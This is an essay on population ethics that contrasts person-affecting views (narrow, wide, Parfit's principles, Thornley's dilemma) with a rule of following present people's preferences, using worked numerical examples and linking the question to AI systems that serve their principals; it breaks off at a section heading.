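# Why obeying present people's preferences differs from adopting a person-affecting ethics

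## Two ways of counting only the people alive now

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. A couple makes such a choice when deciding whether to have another child, and so does a government when deciding how much to spend on fighting climate change, since a warmer Earth may support fewer people. Greaves gives both examples in *Population axiology* and adds that dividing life-saving resources between the young and the old also affects how many people will ever live, because the young may still have children.

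Choices like these force a decision about how much the life of someone who may never exist should matter. One answer is to count only the people alive now, which can mean two things. The first is an ethical view that only the interests of living people count, so a policy's effects on anyone else are morally irrelevant. The second is a rule for making decisions, under which only the wishes of living people count. What this rule implies for future people depends on what living people want, which may include good lives for people who do not exist yet.

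*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) describes a case that helps to separate the two readings. People discover a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the treatment, and human history ends when the last of them dies. If the long lives are good, the two readings agree about this case, since the living want the treatment and benefit from it.

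Suppose instead that the long childless life would still be better for everyone who got it, but most people care more about humanity carrying on than about their own extra centuries, and they vote to ban the treatment. Following the majority's wishes would mean enforcing the ban. An ethics that weighs only living people's interests still favours the treatment, because the ban deprives each living person of centuries of good life. Someone might reply that people are better off when they get the future they want, however many years they lose. Philosophers disagree about this because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

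### Interests and wishes

Weighing a person's interests is different from following their wishes. A judge in a custody case gives great weight to the interests of a two-year-old but takes no instructions from the child. An adult's wishes can also conflict with their interests. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists ignorance of the consequences and addiction among the reasons why people prefer things that harm them. Anyone who serves such a person has to choose between the person's wishes and interests, even when no future people are affected.

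The reasons for leaving future people out also differ. Excluding their interests requires a moral claim, such as that nobody can owe anything to a person who does not exist, while excluding their wishes requires only the practical point that they cannot vote. A legislator can accept the practical point, reject the moral claim and vote for policies that benefit future people.

Political theorists face the same distinction when they ask how a democracy should treat people who do not exist yet. Campos (2020) denies that anyone can politically represent future persons, but he thinks decision-makers can consider future persons' interests. He suggests doing this through the representation of children, whom he regards as partly future members of the public. In *Future Generations in Democracy*, Jensen (2017) asks whether genuine representation would achieve anything that supplements to ordinary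 democracy could not, and he counts a violation of political equality among the drawbacks of such representation.

Könczöl (2013), in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, goes further and denies that future persons have any actual rights or interests. Könczöl wants institutions to rely instead on the psychological fact that people alive today care about future generations. This makes future generations' place in politics less secure than if decision-makers had a duty to weigh their interests, because that duty would remain even if voters stopped caring, while institutions that rely on voters' concern would lose their basis.

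One can also give the vote only to living people and still want them to use it for others. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, sees no way for future people to take part in present decisions, partly because they could never hold their supposed representatives to account. But he wants present voters to look for the morally correct answer to questions about the future, rather than treat them as a contest between their own interests. Tännsjö is a total utilitarian, so for him that answer depends on the welfare of everyone the decision brings into existence. Most of the reasons for a decision may therefore concern the welfare of people who have no vote on it.

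### The terms

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person. Greaves describes a well-being level as an index of how good or bad a state of affairs is for one individual, and in most of the literature each lifetime gets one such number. Differences between these numbers are also usually assumed to be comparable, so that a fall from 10 to 9 is as large a loss as a fall from 4 to 3. Zero marks the point at which a life becomes worth living, and a life below zero is worse than nothing for the person who has it.

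A person's preferences rank outcomes by how much that person wants them. They may concern the person's own life, other people's lives or the state of the world, so what someone prefers can differ from what is best for their own welfare. For example, a mother may prefer the outcome in which she is worse off and her son is better off.

Possible people are people who will exist on some of the available options but not on others. Parfit (1976), in *Rights, interests, and possible people*, contrasts them with future people who will exist whatever anyone now chooses. For example, most decisions that a parliament could take tonight would not affect whether a child due next month will exist. But Tännsjö, following Thomas Schwartz and Parfit, argues that a major policy changes who marries whom and when they conceive, so that after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed under the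 alternative policy. For large political decisions, then, nearly everyone in the distant future is a possible person.

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. The many versions differ mainly over how to treat people who exist in only one of the outcomes. On a narrow view, an outcome is worse for people only if someone who exists in both outcomes is worse off in it. On a wide view, it is worse to create a less happy person than to create a different, happier one.

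An example from Parfit shows how the narrow and wide views differ. Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease and live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. The first child's life is likely to be well worth living, and that child would never exist if Clare waited. Conceiving now is therefore not worse for that child, so a narrow view gives no reason to call it the worse outcome. A wide view does give a reason, in Parfit's version by counting existence itself as a benefit to a person whose life is worth living.

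An impersonal view ranks outcomes by the welfare they contain, regardless of who has it. The total view does this by summing everyone's welfare, including that of people the choice creates. Greaves expresses this sum as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare.

Presentism is the view that only the interests of people alive at the time of choice count morally. It leaves out more people than a narrow view, which still counts a child due next month. Political theorists also use the word for something different, a bias in democratic lawmaking towards the living.

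The present-preference rule requires a decision-maker to choose the outcome that ranks highest when the preferences of people alive now are combined by some stated method. The method might be majority voting, or adding up numbers that measure how strongly each person wants each outcome.

Let N be the set of people alive now, and let w_i(x) be the welfare of person i in outcome x. A presentist who adds up welfare ranks each outcome by the sum of w_i(x) over everyone in N. The present-preference rule instead uses each N member's ranking of whole outcomes, which can depend on anything in the outcome, including what happens to people outside N. A possible person's welfare therefore affects the presentist's sum only if it changes how some living person's life goes, but it affects the present-preference rule's result to whatever extent living people want it to.

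### Three choices

Three hypothetical choices show how these views differ. In each, three people are alive, there are only two options, and everyone's lifetime welfare under each option is known for certain.

| Choice | Option | The three living people | New people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 10 each | none | 30 |
| 1 | Large | 9 each | 100 people at 8 | 827 |
| 2 | Careful | 9 each | 100 people at 8 | 827 |
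| 2 | Careless | 10 each | 100 different people at 3 | 330 |
| 3 | Small | 10 each | none | 30 |
| 3 | Misery | 11 each | 100 people at -2 | -167 |

The total for Large is 27 for the living plus 800 for the new people. The total for Misery is 33 for the living minus 200 for the hundred new people, whose lives are each worse than nothing.

In Choice 1, the living can accept a small loss to create a hundred people with good lives, much as a family might accept a tighter budget to have another child. Parfit would class it as a Different Number Case, since three people exist under one option and 103 under the other. Choice 3 is also a Different Number Case, but in it the living gain by creating people whose lives are bad for them. Tännsjö expects that if a decision produced many miserable people, they would protest at what it did to them. He expects no such protest from people who exist because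 of the decision and have lives worth living.

Choice 2 keeps the number of people at 103 but changes who a hundred of them are. In Parfit's real-world counterpart, a community picks the cheaper of two energy policies, and the extra warming greatly lowers the quality of life in several later centuries. The people living then are not the people who would have lived under the more expensive policy. Careful has the same numbers as Large, so if a view implies different verdicts on the two outcomes, the difference must come from the other option available in each choice.

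One option in each choice gives every living person exactly one extra point: Small in Choice 1, Careless in Choice 2 and Misery in Choice 3. That is all a presentist needs to know, but someone applying the present-preference rule also needs to know what the three people want, which the table leaves out. The three can see the figures for the hundred as well as their own. One may care only about her own point. Another may gladly give his up so that a hundred people can live, or may vote to keep them out because he dislikes crowds. If the three disagree, the result will also depend on how the rule combines their preferences.

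### Why the question arises for AI

Many AI researchers want to build systems that do what people intend. Here, a principal is a person or group whose wishes developers build an AI system to serve. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are currently Anthropic, the businesses and individuals who build on its models, and the users. Together they are a much smaller group than everyone alive.

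The same document distinguishes principals from people whose interests Claude should give weight to. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal. The other party to the conversation is not, but Claude should still care about their wellbeing. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

A system that did only what its principals intended would have no population ethics of its own. In Choice 1, the same system would pick Large if its principals wanted a hundred more people to live and Small if they did not. Claude is not meant to work purely this way, since Anthropic rejects naive instruction-following and wants Claude to act on good values. But the more closely a system follows its principals' wishes, the more its treatment of future people depends on those wishes.

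Gabriel separates six things an AI system could follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. In discussing interests, he asks whether only people now alive count or also those not yet born. He adds in a footnote that a system following human preferences or interests can show concern for future people if present generations care about them or have a stake in their welfare, but that this support probably weakens for people further off in time. He therefore prefers to base concern for future people on the idea that they have value themselves and deserve consideration in the design of powerful technologies. Their interests would then count whatever living people wanted. His suggestion that concern fades with distance in time is a claim about what living people want, and he cites no survey or behavioural evidence for it.

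## How narrow and wide person-affecting views rank populations

Even if future people matter in themselves, as Gabriel suggests, it may not follow that the world is better for having more of them. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected that conclusion in 1973, writing that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, making an existing child happier improves the world, but adding another happy child is neither good nor bad in itself. The new child may still make life better or worse for its parents and siblings.

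The slogan appeals to many people because nobody seems to lose when a couple decides not to have a child. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley compares the decision to a victimless crime, and so perhaps no crime at all. He also describes the opposite intuition, that the lives that never happen could have contained the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable. Philosophers disagree about which intuition is convincing, so he thinks arguments have to settle the matter.

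Parfit turns the thought behind the slogan into two principles. Under the Strong Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. Under the Strong Narrow Deontic Principle, an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. A person can hold one without the other, because the right act does not always produce the best outcome. For example, parents may be right to save their own child rather than several strangers' children, even though it is worse if more children die.

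These principles only rule out certain criticisms. In Choice 1, the three living people have 10 each in Small and 9 each in Large, where a hundred new people also live at 8. Nobody in Small would be better off in Large, so Small cannot be the worse outcome. To conclude that Large is worse, we also need what Parfit calls the Weak Narrow Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people. Large is worse for each of the three living people, so it is in one way worse, and if nothing counts in its favour, Small is better.

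### Present, necessary and actual people

Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, describes many person-affecting views as giving a person's welfare more or less weight depending on the person's "temporal or modal status". Temporal status is when someone exists, and modal status is whether they exist on every option, actually exist, or only possibly exist.

Presentists count only the people alive at the time of choice. Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever is chosen, and actualists count everyone who will in fact exist at some time. Suppose a city is deciding whether to spend ten years replacing its lead water pipes. Necessitarians count a child due next month, but presentists do not. A child conceived in year six probably exists only because the roadworks changed what time its parents came home one evening. If the city goes ahead, only actualists count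 that child.

In Choices 1 and 2, the presentist and the necessitarian count the same people, since the three living people are the only ones who exist under both options. If they add up those people's welfare, both get 30 for Small against 27 for Large, and 30 for Careless against 27 for Careful.

Actualists who add up welfare, entering a zero wherever someone does not exist, cannot rank the options until they know which one will be chosen. If Large is chosen, the hundred new people are actual, and Large scores 827 against 30 for Small. If Small is chosen, only the three living people are actual, and Small scores 30 against 27 for Large. Similarly, in Choice 2, Careful scores 827 against 30 for Careless if Careful is chosen, and Careless scores 330 against 27 for Careful if Careless is chosen. Each option comes out best if it is chosen, which doesn't help someone who has yet to decide. Actualists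 who refuse to compare existence with non-existence avoid this problem, but they then compare only the three living people and rank Small and Careless first.

A necessitarian and a defender of the Weak Narrow Principle consider the same people when there are two options, but may consider different people when there is a third, as an example from Parfit shows. The figures in the example are the ages people live to, and all years of life are equally good.

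| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Nobody exists in all three outcomes, so a necessitarian has no one to count. The Weak Narrow Principle compares the outcomes in pairs. A is worse than B because Tom loses twenty years and nobody in B would gain from a move to A. By the same reasoning, B is worse than C because of Harry, and C is worse than A because of Dick, so every outcome is worse than one of the others.

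Parfit thinks this result is mistaken, because each outcome contains one life of eighty years and one of sixty, so all three are equally good. To avoid this result, the philosopher Larry Temkin suggests that A is worse than B when those are the only options, but that all three are equally good when C is also available. Parfit replies that the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on what else someone could have brought about. He allows that the rightness of an act can depend on this, so a narrow view works better here as a view about acts than as a ranking of outcomes.

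### The non-identity problem

In Choice 2, Careless seems to be worse for no one. The three living people each gain a point. The hundred people at level 3 have lives worth living and would not have existed under Careful, which creates a different hundred at level 8. By the Strong Narrow Principles, Careless is therefore not the worse outcome, and choosing it is not wrong. The Weak Narrow Principle even favours Careless, because Careful is worse for the three living people.

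Parfit named this the Non-Identity Problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to the biology of conception. Egg and sperm cells do not survive for long, and even a split-second delay would probably mean that a different sperm cell fertilised the egg. The problem also comes up in "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which a child with a serious genetic disorder sues over medical negligence. Without the negligence, the parents would probably have had a different child. Negligence law requires that the child be worse off than it would otherwise have been, and most courts have rejected these claims.

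Some philosophers look for a wrong that does not involve making anyone worse off, such as violating a child's right to a decent start in life. Parfit tests this idea by comparing two women. Clare, from the earlier example, can have a child now who will live to forty, or wait and have a different child who will live to eighty. Sarah can only have children who will live to forty. Most people think Sarah does nothing wrong in having a child who is likely to have a good life. If Clare does not wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if Clare acts wrongly, the explanation must involve the other child she could have had.

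Others accept that choices like Clare's are not wrong. David Boonin, who wrote a book on the problem, agrees that they can make things go much worse but keeps the deontic principle. He suggests that our intuitions mislead us because in ordinary life low welfare usually means somebody has been made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who understand the distinction still think it wrong to use up resources that later generations will need.

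Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when another act would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. This does not quite settle Choice 2, because each living person would lose a point under Careful. A defender of Careless could say that the living are not morally required to make this sacrifice. But that defender would be accepting that Careful is better and disputing only how much people must give up for a better outcome. The living give up 3 points between them, and the hundred people in Careful have 500 more points than the hundred in Careless.

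The narrow view ranks outcomes even less plausibly in another of Parfit's cases. In D, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50. In E, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. In F, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10. The Weak Narrow Principle ranks D below E because Kate lives ten years less in D, and E below F because Ruth lives five years less in E. This reverses the ranking nearly anyone would give, because each comparison counts only the one person who exists in both outcomes and leaves out Mary's 70 years and the shortness of Jill's life.

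### Existence as a benefit

Parfit's first solution, in the 1980s, was impersonal. He proposed that if the same number of people will exist in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. He later called this a bad mistake, because many people think that the part of morality concerned with well-being should be explained by what happens to particular people. His 2017 paper offers such an explanation. According to its Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it is less good for people, because it benefits the people in it less than the other outcome would have benefited the people in that outcome.

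This only helps with Choice 2 if existing can be a benefit. The argument against this is that a benefit makes someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and never existing would not have been worse for anyone, so nobody benefits from being created. Parfit rejects the first premise. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship is also good in itself, and he thinks the same is true of most good things in a life. A person whose life contains such things has therefore received something good, even though non-existence would not have been bad for them. He adds that if a life of suffering can be bad for the person created, a happy life can be good for them, although defenders of the procreation asymmetry deny that the two cases are parallel.

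Parfit's change of wording from "worse for" to "less good for" affects how Careless ranks against Careful. Careless is worse for nobody, but it is less good for the hundred people who live under it than Careful would have been for a different hundred. The change also ends Narveson's neutrality about adding people with good lives, because if a good life benefits the person who has it, each additional good life adds a benefit.

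How much it adds depends on how one combines the benefits. Parfit's Wide Collective Principle adds them up, so an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total. Applied alone to Choice 1, the principle ranks Large above Small by 827 to 30. The total view uses the same figures, and Parfit had once assumed that the Collective Principle simply restated that view in person-affecting terms.

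Parfit originally rejected the Collective Principle because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. In 2017 he kept the principle but added a second consideration. On his Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. When these conflict, one has to weigh them. He thinks a population of a million people at level 1,000 is better than one of a hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total wellbeing, but each person in the smaller one has a thousand times as much.

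Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, shows that Parfit's principle does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit gives no formula for weighing the two respects, but he holds that a much greater benefit in one outweighs a slightly greater benefit in the other. Masny argues that the best reading compares ratios. On that reading, the million people are the better population because their individual advantage, a factor of 1,000, is ten times the other side's advantage in total, a factor of 100. But if ten trillion people live at level 1, their total is 10,000 times as large, and the same reasoning makes them the better population.

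One could add a rule that no gain in total welfare can make up for more than a tenfold drop in each person's welfare. Masny tests this on three populations: a thousand people at level 100, a million at level 10 and a billion at level 1. Each step multiplies the total by a hundred and divides individual welfare by ten, so each step is an improvement. If "better than" is transitive, the billion must then be better than the thousand. But the drop from 100 to 1 is more than tenfold, so the rule ranks the thousand above the billion. Parfit cannot avoid this contradiction by giving up transitivity, because he relied on it to criticise the narrow view for ranking outcomes in a circle.

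None of this changes how his principle ranks the populations in Choice 1. Everyone in Small has a better life than everyone in Large, so Small is better for each person, but by a factor of no more than 1.25. Large's total is about 28 times Small's, so on Masny's reading the principle ranks Large above Small by a wide margin.

Choice 2 is harder to rank because Careless contains both the three best lives and the hundred worst, and Parfit deferred the question of unequal outcomes. Masny considers letting total welfare decide whenever neither outcome is better for each person, which ranks Careful higher. Measuring the benefit to each person by average welfare gives the same result, since the average is about 8 in Careful and about 3.2 in Careless. But combining averages with the Dual Principle can make it better to add one person with a bad life than ten people with modestly good lives.

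### Better lives without more lives

Several wide views let a person criticise Careless without concluding that the three people in Choice 1 should accept a loss to create a hundred others.

One simple version requires us to replace a less happy person with a happier one whenever the replacement is one for one. Careful replaces each person at 3 with a person at 8, so this version favours it. In Choice 1, there is nobody in Small to replace, so this version gives no reason to choose Large. Thornley quotes Johann Frick, who defends a similar requirement that someone choosing which of two possible people to create has a reason to create the one for whom they can do better. This reason applies only in a choice between the two.

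Caspar Hare appeals to descriptions. "The people alive next century" picks out different people under Careful and Careless, but somebody fits the description under either option. Those who fit it have 3 under Careless and 8 under Careful, so Careless is worse for the people alive next century, whoever they turn out to be. But no particular person has lost anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Parfit's doubt that any familiar moral principle leads from Hare's claim to the conclusion that a choice is wrong.

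Christopher Meacham's view compares people with their counterparts, or stand-ins, in the other outcome. The hundred people in Careless can be matched with the hundred in Careful. Each person in Careless then falls 5 points short, for a total shortfall of 500, while the living people's total shortfall under Careful is 3. In Choice 1, the hundred people in Large have no counterparts in Small. The only shortfall is the one point each living person loses in Large, so the view ranks Small higher.

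Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, stays closer to the narrow view. He asks what particular people could say for or against an act from their own point of view, and makes no claim about which outcomes are better. In his view, suffering in a life gives a reason that can require us not to create it, even if the life is worth living overall, while happiness gives a reason that permits us to create it but never requires us to.

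He applies this to a choice between creating Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, creating Bobby, who would have the sixty years without the suffering, and creating neither. If the choice were only between Amy and nobody, her happiness could justify creating her despite the suffering. But creating her is wrong when Bobby is an option, because her life contains no more happiness than his, so her happiness cannot justify creating her instead of him.

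Pummer's treatment of Choice 2 depends on why the people in Careless are at 3, which the welfare figures don't show. If they suffer more, their suffering counts against choosing Careless, but if they merely have less happiness, the reasons just described give them no complaint. In Choice 1, the living are not required to choose Large, though the happiness of the hundred may make it permissible.

A compromise, which Parfit discusses as the Two-Tier View, counts existence as a benefit but gives it less weight than a gain to someone who would exist anyway. The ranking can depend on the exact weight. If a point of existential benefit has a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary point, the 800 points in Large weigh as much as 8 ordinary points, which outweighs the 3 that the living lose. In Choice 2, the 500 extra points in Careful weigh as much as 5, so Careful wins too. At a two-hundredth, Large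 still beats Small, by 4 to 3, but Careless beats Careful, by 3 to 2.5.

Parfit objects that any such discount brings back the circle among Tom, Dick and Harry. Going from A to B gives Tom an ordinary gain of twenty years and replaces Dick's eighty years with Harry's sixty. The replacement is a net loss of twenty years of existential benefit, which has less weight than Tom's gain, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B and A is better than C.

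### Thornley's dilemma

Most objections to person-affecting views apply only to particular versions, but Thornley's is meant to apply to all of them. He counts a view as person-affecting if, on that view, creating someone with a good life is permissible but not obligatory when all else is equal. This definition restates Narveson's neutrality as a claim about acts. Thornley's first case, One-Shot Non-Identity, is a choice between creating Amy at welfare level 1 and creating Bobby at welfare level 100. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require creating Bobby.

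Since many philosophers now accept the narrow verdict, Thornley adds a third option to make a harder case, which he calls Expanded Non-Identity.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never exists |
| 2 | never exists | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

A defender of a narrow view has to say which options are now permissible, and Thornley finds every answer implausible. If option 1 is still permissible, one may choose it even though option 3 is better for Amy, creates only people with good lives and leaves them equal. If option 3 is permissible, one may cut Bobby from 100 to 10 to create a second person with a mediocre life. Even total utilitarians would forbid that, because it reduces total welfare from 100 to 20.

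The remaining answer is that only option 2 is permissible. Then adding option 3 makes option 1 wrong, even though option 3 is itself wrong. Thornley compares this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie rather than blueberry. When the waiter tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry.

New options often change what someone may do. In one of Parfit's examples, you may either risk your life to save a stranger or refuse to. If you could also save two strangers at the same risk, saving only one would be wrong. This doesn't seem odd because the added option is a good one, whereas the option added in Thornley's case is one that nobody should take.

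The best reply for a narrow view is that adding option 3 gives Amy a new complaint, because choosing option 1 would then leave her worse off than she could have been. Thornley answers that choosing option 2 does nothing for Amy, since she would never exist. He adds that if complaints like hers can make it wrong to create someone, it may be wrong to have twins, because however the parents divide their attention, each twin would have been better off under some other division.

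A defender might discount any complaint that can be met only by giving someone else a complaint at least as strong. That would solve the problem with the twins. But meeting Amy's complaint means choosing option 3, which gives her 9 more points and Bobby 90 fewer. Her complaint would then be discounted too, and option 1 would be permissible again, although option 3 is better for her.

Wide views avoid this trouble because they require you to create Bobby from the start. Thornley's case against them, Two-Shot Non-Identity, splits the choice in two. You first decide whether to create Amy at level 1 or nobody, and later decide whether to create Bobby at level 100 or nobody. Neutrality makes both options permissible each time. But if you create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, you produce the outcome that wide views forbid in the one-shot case.

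A wide view could allow the sequence. Thornley then imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing. On such a view, you may pull one and then the other. But if someone ties the levers together, so that you can only pull both or neither, pulling both becomes wrong, although the effects on Amy and Bobby are the same.

If the wide view forbids the sequence instead, parents who had Amy decades ago must now have Bobby to avoid doing wrong. Even more strangely, if the order is reversed, a woman who once declined to have an extremely happy child would not be allowed to have a slightly less happy one later, however wonderful that child's life would be.

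Thornley argues that no position in between avoids the problem. Pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied. If it makes no difference whether they are tied, pulling the second after pulling the first is also wrong. If past choices make no difference either, pulling the second is wrong whether or not one pulled the first. But pulling the second lever just means not creating Bobby, so one must create Bobby, and neutrality is false.

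The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers does matter, because it removes the options of creating both people or neither. Thornley replies with a machine whose four buttons create only Amy, only Bobby, both or neither. Risberg's suggestion implies that someone using this machine is permitted to create only Amy at level 1, which supporters of wide views would be unlikely to welcome.

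A better reply is that past choices do matter. Some decision theorists think that people should choose an acceptable plan and stick to it, even when a later step would otherwise be optional. On this view, planning to have Amy and then refuse Bobby is wrong for the same reason as choosing Amy over Bobby in a single decision. Someone who could not have foreseen the second opportunity made no such plan, so this reply avoids some of the strangest verdicts about parents.

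Thornley accepts that past choices may matter in other cases. But by the second decision Amy already exists, and nothing that happens to Bobby will affect her. If the parents must have Bobby for his own sake, they would have had to have him even if Amy had never existed. The reply explains what is wrong with the plan better than it explains why Amy's parents must now have another child. It is still the best reply available to someone who finds neutrality too plausible to give up.

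This argument has less force against Parfit's principle, which implies that each additional good life makes the outcome better. Someone who accepts the principle and also thinks we must bring about the best outcome already agrees with Thornley that neutrality is false. Parfit did not think we must always do what makes things go best. He found it fairly plausible that we ought to give some benefits to people who already exist rather than greater benefits to future people. But he warned that if each generation did this, they might together wreck the Earth.

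### Verdicts on Choices 1 and 2

The table shows which option each view favours when only the two options in each choice are available. It is based on the assumptions that presentists, necessitarians and actualists add up welfare, and that only the welfare of the people in the example matters.

| View | Whose welfare it uses | Choice 1 | Choice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | people alive now | Small | Careless |
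| Necessitarianism | people who exist on every option | Small | Careless |
| Weak Narrow Principle | people who exist in both outcomes | Small | Careless |
| Actualism, with non-existence scored as zero | people who will in fact exist | whichever is chosen | whichever is chosen |
| Counterpart view | each person, compared with a stand-in | Small | Careful |
| Pummer's view | each person, with suffering and happiness treated differently | Small allowed, Large perhaps too | Careful, if people in Careless suffer more |
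| Two-Tier View, existence weighted at 1/100 | everyone, with existential benefits discounted | Large | Careful |
| Two-Tier View, existence weighted at 1/200 | everyone, with existential benefits discounted | Large | Careless |
| Wide Collective Principle | everyone, in total | Large | Careful |
| Wide Dual Principle | everyone, in total and each | Large | Careful |
| Total view (impersonal) | everyone, in total | Large | Careful |

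All four combinations of verdicts appear in the table, so you can't tell what someone would choose just from knowing that they hold a person-affecting view. A government that follows its citizens' wishes agrees with a presentist and disagrees with Parfit if it picks Small, and does the opposite if it picks Large.

The verdicts in every row depend only on who exists under each option and how well their lives go. If the three living people in Choice 1 stopped wanting the hundred to exist, the present-preference rule would switch from Large to Small, but no verdict in the table would change unless the change of mind also affected someone's welfare.

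## How present people's wishes are turned into a choice of population

To find out when a change of mind would flip the result, we have to write down what each living person wants. A simple model gives people two concerns, their own welfare and the welfare of whoever the choice creates. Let S(x) be the summed welfare of the new people in outcome x, and let a_i be the weight that person i puts on it. Person i's utility, a number for how strongly they want the outcome, is then:

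u_i(x) = w_i(x) + a_i × S(x)

The weight is how much of their own welfare a person would give up for each point of welfare the new people gain. Someone with a weight of 0.01 would give up one point so that the new people could have a hundred more points in total, and someone with a weight of zero would give up nothing. The weights in this section are illustrations, not estimates of what people want. The model also assumes that preferences about other people's lives should count, which some philosophers deny.

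In Choice 1, Small gives each of the three living people a utility of 10, while Large gives each 9 + 800a. A person therefore prefers Large if their weight, a, is above 1/800, or 0.00125.

### Adding up what people want

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding such utilities together, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out. He assumed that everyone's preferences, including the decision-maker's, meet certain standards of consistency about risky options, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. He also assumed that the decision-maker prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does. He proved that the decision-maker must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. He argued that the weights should be equal, because someone with the same chance of turning out to be anyone would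 choose that way. The theorem takes the list of people as given, so it cannot settle whether the hundred belong on it.

With equal weights, the sum for the three living people is their total welfare plus A × S(x), where A is the total of their three concerns for new people. In Choice 1, the sum is 30 for Small and 27 + 800A for Large, so Large ranks higher when A is above 3/800, or 0.00375. The same calculation gives a threshold for each of the other choices.

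| Choice | Option that costs the living a point each | Total cost to the living | Difference it makes to new people's summed welfare | It wins if A is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | 3 | 800 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | Careful | 3 | 500 | 0.006 |
| 3 | Small | 3 | 200 | 0.015 |

If A is 0.01, the living give up three points to create a hundred good lives in Choice 1, and they create a hundred miserable lives to gain three points in Choice 3. They do this because the new people have 800 points at stake in Choice 1 and only 200 in Choice 3. A person who cares more about preventing misery than about creating happiness needs a separate, larger weight for lives below zero.

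The sum has the same form as the Two-Tier View, with A as the weight on existential benefits. If A is 0.005, the sum favours Large and Careless, as the Two-Tier View does with that weight. If A is 0, it matches presentism, and if A is 1, it matches the total view. A government could therefore agree with a philosopher on every choice of population for decades. But the philosopher's weight is a claim about how much existence matters, while the government's depends on what its citizens want, so it changes when a citizen dies or reconsiders.

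A can also be greater than 1. Suppose eight billion people each care about a newcomer's welfare a billionth as much as about their own. None of them would make a noticeable sacrifice for the newcomer, but A is 8, because the newcomer's welfare enters the sum once for every person who cares about it. One point of the newcomer's welfare then counts as much as eight points of a living person's own welfare, whereas even the total view counts it as only one.

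### How concern grows with numbers

In the model so far, concern is linear, so twice as much welfare among new people matters twice as much. Large enough numbers can therefore make up for any positive weight, however small. If each of the three has a weight of only 0.00001, A is 0.00003 and Small easily wins Choice 1. But if the choice would create more than 12,500 people at level 8, their total welfare would exceed 100,000 and the living would prefer to create them. More than ten million people at level 0.01 would have the same effect, so people with linear concern can want something close to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

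Many people may instead care strongly that humanity continues, without minding much whether the next century has ten billion people or twenty. We can represent this by capping the amount that new people can add to anyone's utility, say at 0.5. Large then gives each living person at most 9.5, compared with 10 for Small. All three prefer Small however many new people Large would create, so every method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous agreement selects Small.

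The result also depends on how much the living have to give up. If Large took only a tenth of a point from each of them, the threshold for A would fall to 0.000375, and people whose concern stops at 0.5 could prefer Large too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about how a vastly richer society might use its resources, describes a similar effect. As people get richer, an extra dollar usually does less for their own lives, while their wish to help others fades more slowly or not at all. Even weakly altruistic people could therefore eventually spend most of their money on others.

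The same essay gives reasons for doubt. Some selfish wants are also linear, such as wanting 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or wanting to own ever more galaxies. Forethought also roughly estimates that billionaires today give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. This is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it suggests that wealth alone does not make people generous.

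Weights can also be negative. In an option called Bonus, the three living people have 11 each and a hundred new people have 8 each. Every living person is better off than in Small, and the newcomers have good lives, so presentists, Parfit and total utilitarians would all choose Bonus. But if one of the three has a weight of -0.01 and the others have zero, the sum for Bonus is 33 - 8 = 25, compared with 30 for Small. Small therefore ranks higher under the rule, even though the newcomers' arrival would benefit everyone alive.

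Someone who puts a weight of -0.01 on other people's welfare wishes the newcomers ill and would be pleased by Misery. People can oppose newcomers for better reasons. Someone who dislikes crowds might lose 0.04 points for each newcomer, however happy the newcomer is, and that is also enough to defeat Bonus, by 30 to 29. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) discusses the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that bringing people into existence can harm them but can never be good. If that is right, humanity should die out after the present generation. Benatar opposes creating people out of concern for the people who would be created, but in a vote between Bonus and Small, he would vote the same way as the misanthrope.

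### Four ways of combining the same wishes

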